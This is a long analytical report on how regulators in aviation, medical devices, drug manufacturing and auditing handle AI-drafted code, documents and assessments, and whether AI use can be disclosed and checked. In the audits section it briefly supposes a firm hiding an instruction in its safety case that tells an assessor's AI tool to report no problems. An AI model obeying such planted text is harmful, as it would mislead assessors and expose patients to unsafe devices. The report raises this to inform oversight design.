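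Conventional measures of test quality offer only partial protection. Code coverage, which Slotosch's toolchain relies on, measures how much of the code the tests have run. In the pump, the flawed function treats a drug with no library entry as having no limit. If the agent wrote a separate branch for missing entries, coverage would show that no test had run it, and an engineer might then notice the problem. But the function might have no such branch and instead look up the limit, receive a zero and treat that as "no limit". The agent's tests could then run every line without trying an unlisted drug, and coverage would not reveal that the code to handle one was missing.

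AI-written requirements are harder to guard against because everything else depends on them. One of Charrier's examples of useful AI is a tool that works out the intended function of existing code and writes the missing requirements, which would appeal to a firm that wants to certify old software. Given the flawed dose check, the tool might write that the pump applies no limit to unlisted drugs. A separate engineer could then independently write tests from that requirement, the code would pass them, and an assessor would find that the code, requirements and tests all agreed.

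A firm can reduce the risk by deciding which parts of the software need independent checks. It could let an agent write both the code and the tests for the pump's display, but have a person write the requirements and tests for the dose check without seeing the agent's code. The aviation rule on dissimilar tools helps with less clear cases. If one agent writes the code and another writes the tests, the firm should be able to explain why they would not make the same mistake. Using separate chat sessions offers weak protection. Using different models and giving the test writer only the requirement is better, but doesn't help if the requirement is wrong.

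### Whether authorship matters once someone has proved the code

Many engineers would reply that all this matters only because ordinary testing is incomplete. Each test covers one input, but a mathematical proof can show that a function behaves correctly for every possible input, and then it makes no difference whether a person, a model or a random generator wrote the function. The standards allow for such proofs. EASA accepts a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) gives requirements and guidance on using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software.

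Until recently the argument mattered little in practice, because proofs were so expensive. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a much cheaper approach in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). The report describes a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

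A conventional program checks every step of Claude's proofs and rejects any proof with a gap, so no one has to trust Claude. In aviation terms, Claude is an unqualified tool whose output another tool verifies, and a firm would need to qualify only the checker. Under the table above, the checker would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 at levels A and B if the firm also used the proofs to drop some of its tests. Qualifying a small deterministic checker would be far easier than qualifying a language model.

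A proof is a strong answer to the problem of unreliable authors, but only for the property it proves. One result in Anthropic's report shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a family of serious faults, including some that the FDA found in infusion pumps. Such a proof would not show that a dose check blocks an overdose. The flawed function could be free of memory errors and still let the pump deliver any amount of an unlisted drug.

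To catch that flaw, someone has to state the right property. Suppose the engineer asks for a proof that, for every drug in the library, the pump blocks any dose above the drug's limit. The flawed function satisfies this property, so the proof succeeds. If the property also requires the pump to block any drug without a library entry, the proof fails and exposes the flaw. The proof checker can't determine which property the hospital needs. If an agent wrote the code, the property and the proof, it could make the same omission in the property as in the code.

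Exhaustive testing has the same limitation. A dose check that takes one of 2,000 drugs, a 16-bit concentration and a 16-bit rate has about 8.6 trillion possible inputs, which a computer could test in ten days at ten million a second. But the test also needs the right answer for each input, which usually comes from a second program written from the same requirement. And if the tester takes the 2,000 drugs from the library, the test won't include any drug missing from the library.

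Even with proof and full testing, authorship therefore still matters, but for the requirements and properties rather than the code, where reviewers now spend most of their effort. The requirements and properties are much shorter than the code, so a person can realistically write them, or at least read every line. AI can still help. Rakow, in *AI-Based Engineering*, proposes using generative AI to explore scenarios and discuss what stakeholders expect, in order to build up a formal description of the system, not to replace established methods. An agent asked to list everything that could go wrong with a drug library might well suggest the missing entry, and an engineer could then decide what the pump should do about it.

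For code with a proof, it would help an assessor to know who wrote the property that was proved, whether that person had seen the code, and which parts of the pump's behaviour no proof covers. A statement that "AI wrote this function" would be of almost no use.

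## Medical devices and medicines: inspection records and draft limits on AI

The infusion pump's dose check falls under medical-device standards, which rely on the same kind of evidence as the aviation and car standards. The main software standard is IEC 62304, which covers planning, specification, design, coding, testing and maintenance. Its integrity levels are classes A, B and C, and a dose check that could allow a fatal overdose would normally belong in class C, the highest. The standard does not specify who or what should write the code.

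### What a US device submission says about software

When a pump maker applies to FDA, reviewers normally work from the documents it sends about its software. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such applications, goes further in *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), saying that FDA never sees the code, only the documentation, risk file and test evidence that describe it.

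FDA's 2023 guidance on submissions for device software recommends that a maker at the Enhanced level, which covers most infusion pumps, describe the software and provide its requirements, architecture and detailed design. The maker should also send the risk file, the plans and results for unit and system tests, the version history and a list of known unfixed faults. For its development practices, the maker can either supply the plans or declare that it follows IEC 62304.

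The risk file records each hazard, the measure that controls it and the evidence that the measure works. In the pump's file, one entry might list an overdose caused by a mistyped rate as the hazard, the dose check as the control and the agent's passing tests as the evidence. The entry would look the same if an engineer had written independent tests.

FDA's list does not include a record of who or what wrote the code. The pump maker can therefore submit an AI-drafted dose check without mentioning the agent and still provide every document listed in the guidance.

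Two other duties come close to a disclosure mandate. A 510(k) applicant must state that it believes its information is accurate and that it has omitted no material fact. A reviewer might well consider it material that one agent wrote both the code and its tests, but the guidance gives a maker no reason to think so. FDA's rules also require a maker to validate software used to automate device design or testing, which could cover a coding agent. The maker keeps the validation records on its own premises, so an inspector could ask for them, but a reviewer deciding on the application would not normally have them.

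Earlier changes in how firms write software suggest that, without a question on the form, FDA will not be able to count users of coding agents from the public summaries of cleared devices. Many consultants once thought that FDA would reject devices developed in short, repeated cycles instead of one long sequence. Innolitics found summaries that mention such methods, and assumes that many more makers used them without mentioning it, so FDA could not have counted those makers from the summaries.

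Innolitics argues that this does not matter much because, whoever wrote the code, compliance with the rules depends on the evidence around it. In the article's example, heart specialists use a language model to write a working prototype that detects early heart failure. The consultancy would keep the prototype's core logic, document its requirements, analyse its hazards and add ordinary code that rejects bad inputs, handles crashes and checks that outputs fall within a plausible range.

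Innolitics sells this service, but the argument fits how FDA reviews software. The argument works less well for the dose check. The function's only outputs are "allow" and "block", and both are always plausible, so a range check would catch nothing. An input check that refused any drug without a library entry would remove the flaw, but somebody would first have to think of that case, and the agent's tests did not cover it.

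### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP) for code whose history the maker can't fully trace. It covers generally available software not developed for the device, such as an open-source maths library, and older software without adequate development records. A maker may use SOUP if it identifies each item and its version, states what the item has to do and considers how it could fail. For riskier software, the maker must also check the supplier's published list of known faults.

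An AI-drafted dose check doesn't clearly meet the definition of SOUP (software of unknown provenance). The agent wrote it for this pump, so it isn't generally available software. If the firm kept adequate records of the requirement, the review and the test results, an assessor would probably treat the check as the firm's own code. An undocumented function that a doctor generated for a prototype a year earlier looks much more like SOUP.

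If a regulator classified all AI-drafted code as SOUP, the maker would have to list it. This would work as a disclosure mandate without a new law, but it could weaken the checking. A maker usually can't see how a supplier designed a library, so IEC 62304 does not require the detailed design and unit-level checks for SOUP that it requires for a firm's own class C code. The pump maker could then do less work on the dose check if an agent wrote it. The duty to review known faults would also achieve nothing, since nobody publishes a fault list for a newly written function.

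The category fits libraries that an agent adds to a project without being asked. When Innolitics takes over an AI-written prototype, it looks for these libraries and replaces any that are insecure or outdated. Libraries added this way also belong in the software bill of materials that FDA requires for connected devices.

### Devices that contain AI

FDA has written far more about AI inside devices than about AI that engineers use to build them. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The agency is considering an approach inspired by how the medical profession tests and licenses clinicians (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A maker would test the finished device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. The discussion paper grades risk by how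 independently the device acts and how severe the consequences could be.

FDA's reason for a new approach is that a device with generative AI may accept so many inputs, and give so many outputs, that testing a representative sample is impractical. An AI-drafted dose check with only three inputs does not have this problem, so existing methods suit it. The discussion paper is unlikely to settle whether the pump maker has to declare its coding agent.

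### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

One US rule on AI in health software tried giving expert readers detailed disclosures. In December 2023 the health department's office for health information technology completed a rule for certified health-record software, which most US hospitals use. By the start of 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, had to let users see 31 facts about it, including its purpose, the uses to avoid, its training data and its performance in outside tests. In December 2025 the same office proposed dropping this requirement, along with many other rules for such software.

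The proposal is weak evidence that clinicians did not read the 31 facts, because it came within a year of the deadline and the office's stated aim was to cut the burden on developers. Health-record systems routinely log what their users open, so a few hospitals could have checked who opened the facts and how often.

The rule's design gives reason to expect that few bedside clinicians would read the information. It made the facts available on request, and a doctor responding to a sepsis alert has little time to open a page about training data. Fung and colleagues proposed testing whether information arrives as part of a routine decision, and here it did not. It would fit better into the work of a hospital committee that decides whether to switch a tool on. An FDA reviewer's position is closer to the committee's than to the doctor's, but a reviewer who received 31 facts about every AI-assisted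 function in a pump would probably stop reading them.

### The Purolea letter

Inspectors visit a firm and can ask how it produced its documents, while reviewers judge what the firm sends them. From 28 to 30 October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA's warning letter to the firm, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), sent on 2 April, contained a separate passage on the inappropriate use of AI.

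The firm had told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production records, which set out how to make each batch. Nobody had properly reviewed these documents. The inspectors pointed out that the firm had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires before a drug goes on sale. The firm replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

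FDA cited Purolea under 21 CFR 211.22(c), a long-standing regulation that is not specific to AI. It makes a drug firm's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect the drug. A firm that had copied its procedures from a textbook without reading them would have broken the same rule. FDA did not forbid AI, but if Purolea starts making drugs again, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces. This report classes that requirement as a conditional permission.

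Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), also read the letter as an objection to unreviewed and inaccurate documents, not to AI drafting. Richardson noticed that FDA didn't ask what the firm had typed into the tool or what sources the tool drew on. The published letter has a few words blacked out after its references to the AI agents, probably the product's name, so other firms using the same product can't tell that they should check their procedures.

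The disclosure changed less than the attention it received might suggest. The inspectors also found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, had not adequately tested its ingredients and had not reviewed batch records before release. Any inspector would have written up those failures even if the owner had not mentioned AI. The disclosure explained several of them and allowed FDA to attach a specific condition to any future production, but it came too late to protect people who had already bought the products.

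The agent's most serious error was leaving out process validation, which is compulsory. A reviewer who did not know that could have read every page the agent wrote and still approved the work, just as the pump engineer approved a dose check that lacked a case for unlisted drugs. FDA's condition therefore depends on someone in the quality unit already knowing the rules.

The case may discourage other firms from disclosing their AI use. Purolea volunteered the information, apparently as an excuse, and FDA publicly reprimanded it for using AI under a separate heading. Another firm with the same unreviewed documents might say that its staff had written them. FDA could reduce this risk by making clear in later letters that it is citing the missing review, not the use of AI, and by giving some credit to firms that disclose AI use before an inspector asks.

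The Purolea letter is a single case, so it cannot be used to estimate how many drug makers use AI in this way. FDA cited a regulation that covers finished drugs, and the documents were specifications and procedures, not software. Device makers have comparable duties to review designs and approve documents before using them, so an inspector could apply the same reasoning to a pump maker's unread AI-written test plan, though the letter is not evidence that any inspector has.

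### Europe's draft ban on generative AI in critical manufacturing

European regulators proposed stricter rules for the same industry in draft Annex 22, on which the European Commission and PIC/S consulted from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The draft mostly concerns models that run in a factory, such as one that accepts or rejects finished products. It allows these models in critical applications if they are deterministic and don't change during use.

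The draft text PIC/S published advises against using generative AI in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits generative AI in other manufacturing work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable. IFPMA (2026), a federation of drug companies, describes generative AI as excluded from the draft, which could suggest that the subject is merely left for another document. The draft does exclude such models from its scope, but it also advises firms not to use them in critical applications.

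Purolea's specifications show how the American and European approaches differ. A drug's specification sets the limits for its strength and purity, so using a language model to write one arguably has a direct impact on product quality. Under the European draft, firms should not do this, while in the United States they may if the quality unit reviews the result. A ban would probably also have made an owner like Purolea's less open with inspectors, even if staff had checked the documents carefully.

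Industry bodies objected strongly. ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications where a firm had evaluated it rigorously and justified its use based on risk. It argued that a simple split between critical and non-critical work ignores the degrees of risk in between, and that the draft does not define "direct impact". It warned that without a definition, cautious firms would apply the restriction too widely. It seems just as likely that a firm that wanted to use a language model would decide that its application was not critical, much as New York employers decided that their hiring tools fell outside the city's law.

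Others criticized the test of identical outputs. A post on the ISPE blog argued that trained staff don't always give the same answer to the same question either. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, agreed that drug factories have always had to manage variation in people and laboratory tests. GMP is good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines. But Drapeau thinks varying outputs are the smaller part of the problem. A firm that rents a language model usually can't inspect its training data, can't tell from the model's confidence whether a fact is right, and may not learn when the vendor changes the model.

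Several of the draft's controls would therefore be hard to apply to language models even if the ban disappeared. One requires that a model's test cases were not used to train it. A firm can guarantee this for a small model trained on its own photographs of tablets, but not for a language model trained on much of the public internet. Another control requires a confidence threshold below which the model declines to answer. A language model can give a wrong answer fluently, so the threshold might never trigger.

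### Why regulators doubt that human review is enough

The regulators' reasons are known mainly from Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector who leads the drafting. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarised a talk that Alstrup gave in December 2025, though none of the agencies involved vetted the summary. According to the summary, language models invent facts with confidence, and their training rewards answering over admitting ignorance. The drafting group was weighing three options: keep the ban, allow language models with human review, or allow them with technical safeguards.

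Human reviewers may check less carefully when a tool is usually right. Suppose a factory's staff misclassify 2% of deviations, which are departures from procedure that a firm has to classify by risk. A model misclassifies 4%, but a reviewer catches three-quarters of its mistakes, so only 1% of deviations end up misclassified, fewer than without the model. After a year of mostly correct suggestions, the reviewer catches only a third of the mistakes, and 2.7% of deviations end up misclassified, which is worse than having no model.

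Under the draft, a firm that tests a model less because a person checks its output should monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task, and keep records. The firm should also show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured their own staff's error rate, so they could not make the comparison.

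Human review can also miss errors that show up only across many decisions. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a European client whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each deviation. The quality team approved every proposal, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari compared several months of results by site, he found that one site's deviations had never ranked above medium. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this one did packaging. Without words such as "sterile", the model rated the packaging site's deviations too low, including some that should have been high.

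This is one consultant's account of one client, but no reviewer could have seen the pattern by looking at single deviations. A pump maker faces the same risk if its coding agent routinely fails to handle missing values. Each function might pass review on its own, but a comparison of 50 AI-drafted functions would show that none handles a missing value. The firm can make that comparison only if it has recorded which functions the agent drafted, so it has reason to keep such records even where no regulator requires them.

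Technical safeguards also raise the question of who holds the evidence. Alstrup described an inspection at a large drug company that had relied on its cloud supplier's assurances about a critical system nobody had validated. The supplier then refused to deal with the auditors, and the company's product was approved four months late. A firm that relied on a model vendor's safeguards could face the same problem.

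Drapeau proposes testing the person and the tool together, as drug makers already do when they rehearse sterile filling with a harmless liquid instead of the drug. A firm would plant known errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, and see whether a particular reviewer, using a particular version of the model for a particular task, found them under normal time pressure. It would repeat the test whenever the reviewer, model version or task changed. The results would give an inspector better evidence than a signature, but repeating the test would be expensive with a model that its vendor updates every few weeks.

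### The workshop and the present state of the draft

At a meeting on 4 February 2026, associations of European drug companies asked regulators for more flexibility on language models in critical work. They also asked which uses of generative AI were acceptable in applications to regulators, and how openly they had to declare AI-generated content. Regulators replied that they had no position on these points yet, according to the notes published by EMA (2026).

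The draft received about 1,300 comments according to the notes and 5,600 according to McGhee's summary, which may include comments on the two other documents in the same consultation. The main complaint was about prohibiting a technology outright. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that many stakeholders opposed this and wanted rules based on risk and intended use.

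By May, EMA was seriously considering judging a model by its impact on the product and the patient instead of by whether its outputs vary. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the European inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters would decide whether to do so. The change would move the annex away from regulating the technology and towards making each firm manage its own risks.

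EMA then held a two-day workshop, open on 30 June and limited to the drafting group on 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the workshop's questions. Experts had to consider how reliably safeguards can prevent invented data, whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards, and what evidence would prove that a safeguard still works after the underlying model changes.

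The answers came mostly from people with an interest in relaxing the ban. EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of three industry bodies as leaders of all six topics. Drug companies know their factories best, and the drafting group could discount what it heard on the second day. Still, nobody on the agenda was assigned to argue for the restriction, and an overseer that wants to know where a ban is worth keeping should probably ask somebody to do so.

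The restriction has not taken effect. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors plan to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting put publication in early 2027. The revised wording on generative AI is not public.

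The episode has therefore tested whether a use restriction can survive consultation, but not whether firms would obey one. No inspector has had to look for a forbidden language model in a drug factory, and the draft does not explain how to find one. If the final text replaces the ban with human review or technical safeguards, inspectors will need to know where a firm used generative AI before they can check either. The draft's human-review clauses already call for records where a person relies on a lightly tested model. Extending this record-keeping to every AI-drafted specification would help inspectors find where firms used generative AI.

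## Audits: AI in the work of those who check others

Inspectors and assessors can use AI too. Suppose the pump maker hires an independent assessor to judge its safety case. The assessor asks a language model to read 4,000 pages of requirements, test results and review records and list the weak points. If the model overlooks the dose check, the assessor may sign a favourable report without looking at that function.

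Tests, a reviewer and the assessor can all catch a mistake in the maker's code, but at most a regulator is left to catch a mistake in the assessor's reading, and the regulator may rely on the assessor's report. Anyone who has the code can also run it again, whereas the assessor delivers a signed opinion, and the hospital that relies on it rarely sees the work behind it. The opinion can be worded the same way whether the assessor spent a week reading carefully or relied on a summary that nobody checked.

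Further problems arise when both the maker and the assessor use AI. If the maker's coding agent and the assessor's tool run on the same model, the tool may overlook the missing library entry for the same reason the agent did. The maker also writes the documents that the tool reads, so a dishonest firm could hide an instruction in its safety case telling the assessor's model to report no problems, much as ICML hid instructions in its papers.

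Most of the evidence on AI use by checkers comes from financial audits. A company's auditor publishes a short opinion and keeps the supporting work in an audit file, which investors never see but the audit regulator can inspect.

### How the largest UK firms approve their tools

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approve software for audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reflects what the firms reported in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids. Some firms were already using other machine learning to pick out unusual transactions.

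All six firms tested tools before releasing them widely, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. The FRC calls the approval process certification. It resembles tool qualification in aviation, except that most of the firms put every centrally approved tool through the same process, whatever the risk. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification documents. Firms usually recertified a tool only when it changed, and they mostly relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice that it needed recertifying. One firm required recertification at least every three years.

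Firms knew much less about what happened after they released a tool. They generally relied on controls such as blocking unauthorised downloads, rather than checking that audit teams used only approved, current tools. Firms that counted users typically did so to manage software licences. No firm formally measured how its tools affected audit quality, so a firm could show the FRC that a tool had passed its tests, but not that audits using it missed fewer errors.

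### The 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covers language models and agents that carry out several steps with some autonomy, and names three risks to audit quality. The tool's output may be deficient, because a language model can invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. An auditor may misuse a sound output, for instance by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of the whole set. The firm's method may also fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works and people use it as intended.

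Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output through the tool's design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review. The FRC lets them rely more on some of these and less on others, so a firm that tests a tool thoroughly may need less review of each output. Two worked examples show how much firms can shift this balance.

| | Summarising board minutes | Choosing contracts to test |
|---|---|---|
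| Tool's task | Points the auditor to the most relevant passages | Scores every contract for the risk that the company misstated revenue |
| Human check | The auditor reads the minutes as well | No routine check of each score, but the auditor considers whether the results fit what they know of the company |
| Main source of confidence | Human reading | Testing before release |

The contract tool is the harder case because auditors test only the contracts it selects. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, 40 of them risky, and the tool selects 50. If 36 of those are risky, four risky contracts remain among the 950 that nobody examines. An auditor who checked 50 of the 950 at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one. If the tool had missed 20 risky contracts, the chance would be about two in three. A random check of this size is therefore a reasonable way to detect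 a badly failing tool, but it would usually miss a slightly weak one. In its example, the FRC expects staff to stay alert to signs that the contracts left out are riskier than the tool suggested, but it does not require a random check.

The FRC accepts a higher risk of deficient output from either tool if using it still leaves a lower risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternative would. This comparison is sensible because an auditor who picks 50 contracts by hand will also miss some risky ones. But a firm can make the comparison properly only if it knows how often its existing methods fail, and the six firms had not been measuring the effect of their tools.

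### What goes on the file

For AI that assesses risk or gathers audit evidence, FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) had already suggested that the audit file briefly describe the tool and its purpose, give its version, and record the data or prompts the team entered and any changes to the tool's settings. The team should also note why the tool suited this audit, who approved it and how the output affected its conclusions. The firm can keep the tool's development history and test results centrally. If the firm's software blocks every version except the latest approved one, the firm can document that control centrally and leave the version number off each file.

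In the contract example, the auditor records that AI was used and why, which contracts it selected, the risk signs in each one and the tests that followed. An inspector could repeat those tests. This record is much closer to a verifiable disclosure than a sentence about AI assistance, although the firm still controls the file and the central records.

AI that only supports the work, such as by drafting working papers or looking for gaps in them, may not need to be recorded in the audit file. The test is whether an experienced auditor would need the information to understand the basis for the opinion or a significant matter in the audit. The FRC also accepts less documentation when people have checked every output against its source, because this makes the use of AI less relevant. DO-178C treats tools similarly.

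Even if auditors must record their use of AI, the record can be missing where the human check failed. An auditor who approves an AI-drafted working paper without reading it properly may leave a file that looks as if a person wrote it, and an inspector would not know to look harder. The FRC also worries that excessive record-keeping will take time away from the audit. Automatic logs could address both concerns, since they would take the auditor little time and let an inspector find every AI-drafted page.

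The FRC documents cover records for the firm and its inspectors, and do not call for auditors to tell investors about AI use. As a form of disclosure, these records mainly help the overseer decide where to look. The documents are guidance, and FRC (2025) stated that the first one created no new regulatory requirements.

AI has not changed who is responsible for an audit either. The FRC wrote in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that "the human auditor is always accountable", meaning the firm and the individual authorised to sign the opinion. It added that it had not issued the guidance in response to poor-quality audits, but this is weak reassurance about AI because the 2025 review had found no firm that formally measured the effect of its tools.

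### What the US regulator has decided so far

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, amended two standards in June 2024 to cover "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic information. Deloitte's *PCAOB Clarifies Requirements Related to Use of Technology-Assisted Analysis* (2024) reports that the amendments are meant to reduce the risk that an auditor who uses such analysis gives an opinion without enough appropriate evidence. They apply to financial years beginning after 15 December 2025, so most companies will receive their first audit opinion under them in early 2027.

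The amendments deal with evidence, whatever software the auditor uses. CalCPA, a state accountancy society, notes that they explicitly exclude rules specific to AI and rules on how firms govern AI tools. An auditor who relied on a language model's false summary of a contract might well breach the amendments for lack of evidence, but the amendments don't require the auditor to record the model's role in the work.

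The PCAOB has responded to generative AI mostly by gathering information. PCAOB (2024) described the technology's use in audits as limited but evolving quickly. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that by November 2025 board member Christina Ho was saying that the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed guidance on model testing, documentation and quality control.

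The firms want guidance too, but not detailed rules. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* collects their 2026 comments to the PCAOB. PwC called AI the board's "foremost priority". EY warned that premature or overly prescriptive standards could hinder tools that improve audits. KPMG argued that AI affects so many parts of an audit that one comprehensive rule could not cover it. Deloitte warned that hasty rules could soon become too narrow, while slow ones could leave auditors without help. The firms have an interest in light rules because they would have to follow them, but KPMG's point is a strong objection to a single ban or a single disclosure form.

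The PCAOB's staff plan to issue guidance on the use of AI by companies and their auditors, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, which uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. They had not issued it as of November 2026. The American Institute of CPAs, the main US accountancy body, published a practice aid in October (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026). On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant released a statement on AI in financial reporting, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

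For now, the two countries differ mainly on record-keeping. British auditors know what their regulator would like them to document about an AI tool, while American auditors have to work it out from general standards on evidence and documentation.

### Naming the partner

An earlier audit disclosure reform resembles the FRC's emphasis on a person who answers for the work. For financial years starting from April 2008, UK law required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the opinion in their own name as well as the firm's. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared audits before and after the change. After it, company accounts showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits, auditors more often qualified their opinions (stated a reservation about the accounts), and audit fees rose.

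From 2017, the United States required audit firms to name the lead partner on an audit in a form filed with the PCAOB. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared the affected audits with several control groups and found little evidence that the rule changed audit quality or fees.

The difference between the two results is hard to explain with confidence. The British rule came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. It also required a signature, which may feel more personal than an entry in a database. In both countries the firm and the client already knew who the partner was, so naming the partner gave new information only to outsiders.

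The American result is a reason not to rely on accountability alone to govern AI use. A rule that an assessor remains responsible for an AI-assisted opinion does not show whether the assessor read the dose check. Audit partners were already responsible for their audits before the rules required them to be named, and publishing their names did not reliably change the work.

Since 2019, US auditors have had to publicly describe critical audit matters, the parts of an audit that required especially difficult judgement. The PCAOB reports that people still disagree about how useful these descriptions are, and its staff plan a further review before deciding whether to change them.

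### Criticisms that stay private if the firm fixes them

The PCAOB also uses publicity as a threat. When its inspectors find faults in an audit firm's system of quality control, US law keeps that part of the report private for 12 months. The PCAOB publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the faults to the board's satisfaction by then. In 2011, Deloitte became the first of the four largest firms to have such criticisms published. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that audit firms lost market share after the board published criticisms of them, so publication seems to hurt firms.

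This arrangement could suit AI use because it penalizes companies for leaving a problem unfixed. If the pump maker could tell an inspector that nobody had properly reviewed 60 AI-drafted functions, and keep that admission private by reviewing them within a set time, disclosure would do it less harm and it would have less reason to hide its AI use. By contrast, FDA published Purolea's admission in a warning letter.

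The drawback is that outsiders don't know about the problem, so investors may rely for a year on audits from a firm whose faults are known to the overseer. Patients could not reasonably wait that long, so a device regulator would need an exception for any fault that might affect pumps already in use. The public also has to trust the overseer's private decision that the firm has fixed the problem.

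### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

An advisory report can contain errors that its reader could not have anticipated. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for an independent assurance review of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

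In October 2025 the department replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

Readers could catch these errors by checking whether the references existed. A model might instead have produced an equally wrong description of the penalty system without a false reference, and the reader would have had to repeat the review to find the error. The late disclosure probably also did Deloitte more harm than an early one would have, if Schilke and Reimann are right that trust falls further when other people expose AI use.

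Early disclosure alone might have achieved little. A statement in the first version that Deloitte had used a language model would have alerted a careful reader but left the invented sources in place. A person who checked each reference against the original would have found and removed them. The corrected report said the tool ran on the department's own cloud account, so the department may have had records to check a disclosure against, if anyone had asked for one.

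### Two professions disagree about telling clients

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, a professional body based in London, brought its standard on the responsible use of AI into force on 9 March 2026. When AI has a material impact on a surveying service, members must tell the client in writing beforehand when and for what purpose they will use it. They must also use professional judgement to assess whether the output is reliable, and record their reasoning. The standard therefore combines a disclosure mandate with conditional permission to use AI.

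The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) reached a different answer in Case 24-02. In the hypothetical case, an engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and then to prepare design documents. The engineer reviewed the report thoroughly but did only a cursory check of the design documents, which left out safety features that local regulations required. The board objected to the poor supervision of the design documents but concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI use unless the contract required it, just as with other design software.

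NSPE reasons that the engineer who takes responsibility for the work answers for all of it, whichever tools contributed. This works best when the client can inspect what they receive. The client in the case noticed the problems, including a report that read as if two people had written it. It works less well for an assessor's opinion, because a hospital can't tell from a certificate that a model read the safety case and a person read only the model's summary.

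The RICS rule addresses that gap but lets the surveyor decide what counts as a material impact, a weakness it shares with New York's hiring law. Disclosure also helps only if the client can act on it. A commercial property owner can ask for a human valuation or choose another surveyor. A pump maker that learns its assessor uses AI may just be pleased with a lower fee, although patients are the people who most need a careful assessment.

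### Safety assessors and certification bodies

There is little published evidence on how safety assessors and certification bodies use AI, and there seems to be no equivalent of the FRC's review of the six audit firms. The best-known example comes from a regulator, the FDA, which introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help its staff, including scientific reviewers, read and summarise documents. The next month CNN reported that FDA employees said Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented research. The FDA's leaders replied that staff did not have to use it. The reports don't show whether any such error affected an approval.

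An assessor who uses AI could adapt the FRC's file record. In the report on the pump, the assessor could list which parts of the safety case a person read in full, which only a tool processed, and what the assessor did about each problem the tool flagged. If the list showed that only a tool had processed the dose check, FDA could ask for a person to read it before approving the pump.

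## Technical tests: can an AI-use statement be checked?

An overseer who doubted the pump maker's claim that an engineer wrote the dose check by hand could examine the code for signs of a model's style or look for traces of the work, such as usage logs. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 show these methods are much better at confirming AI use than at ruling it out.

### Detectors for finished code

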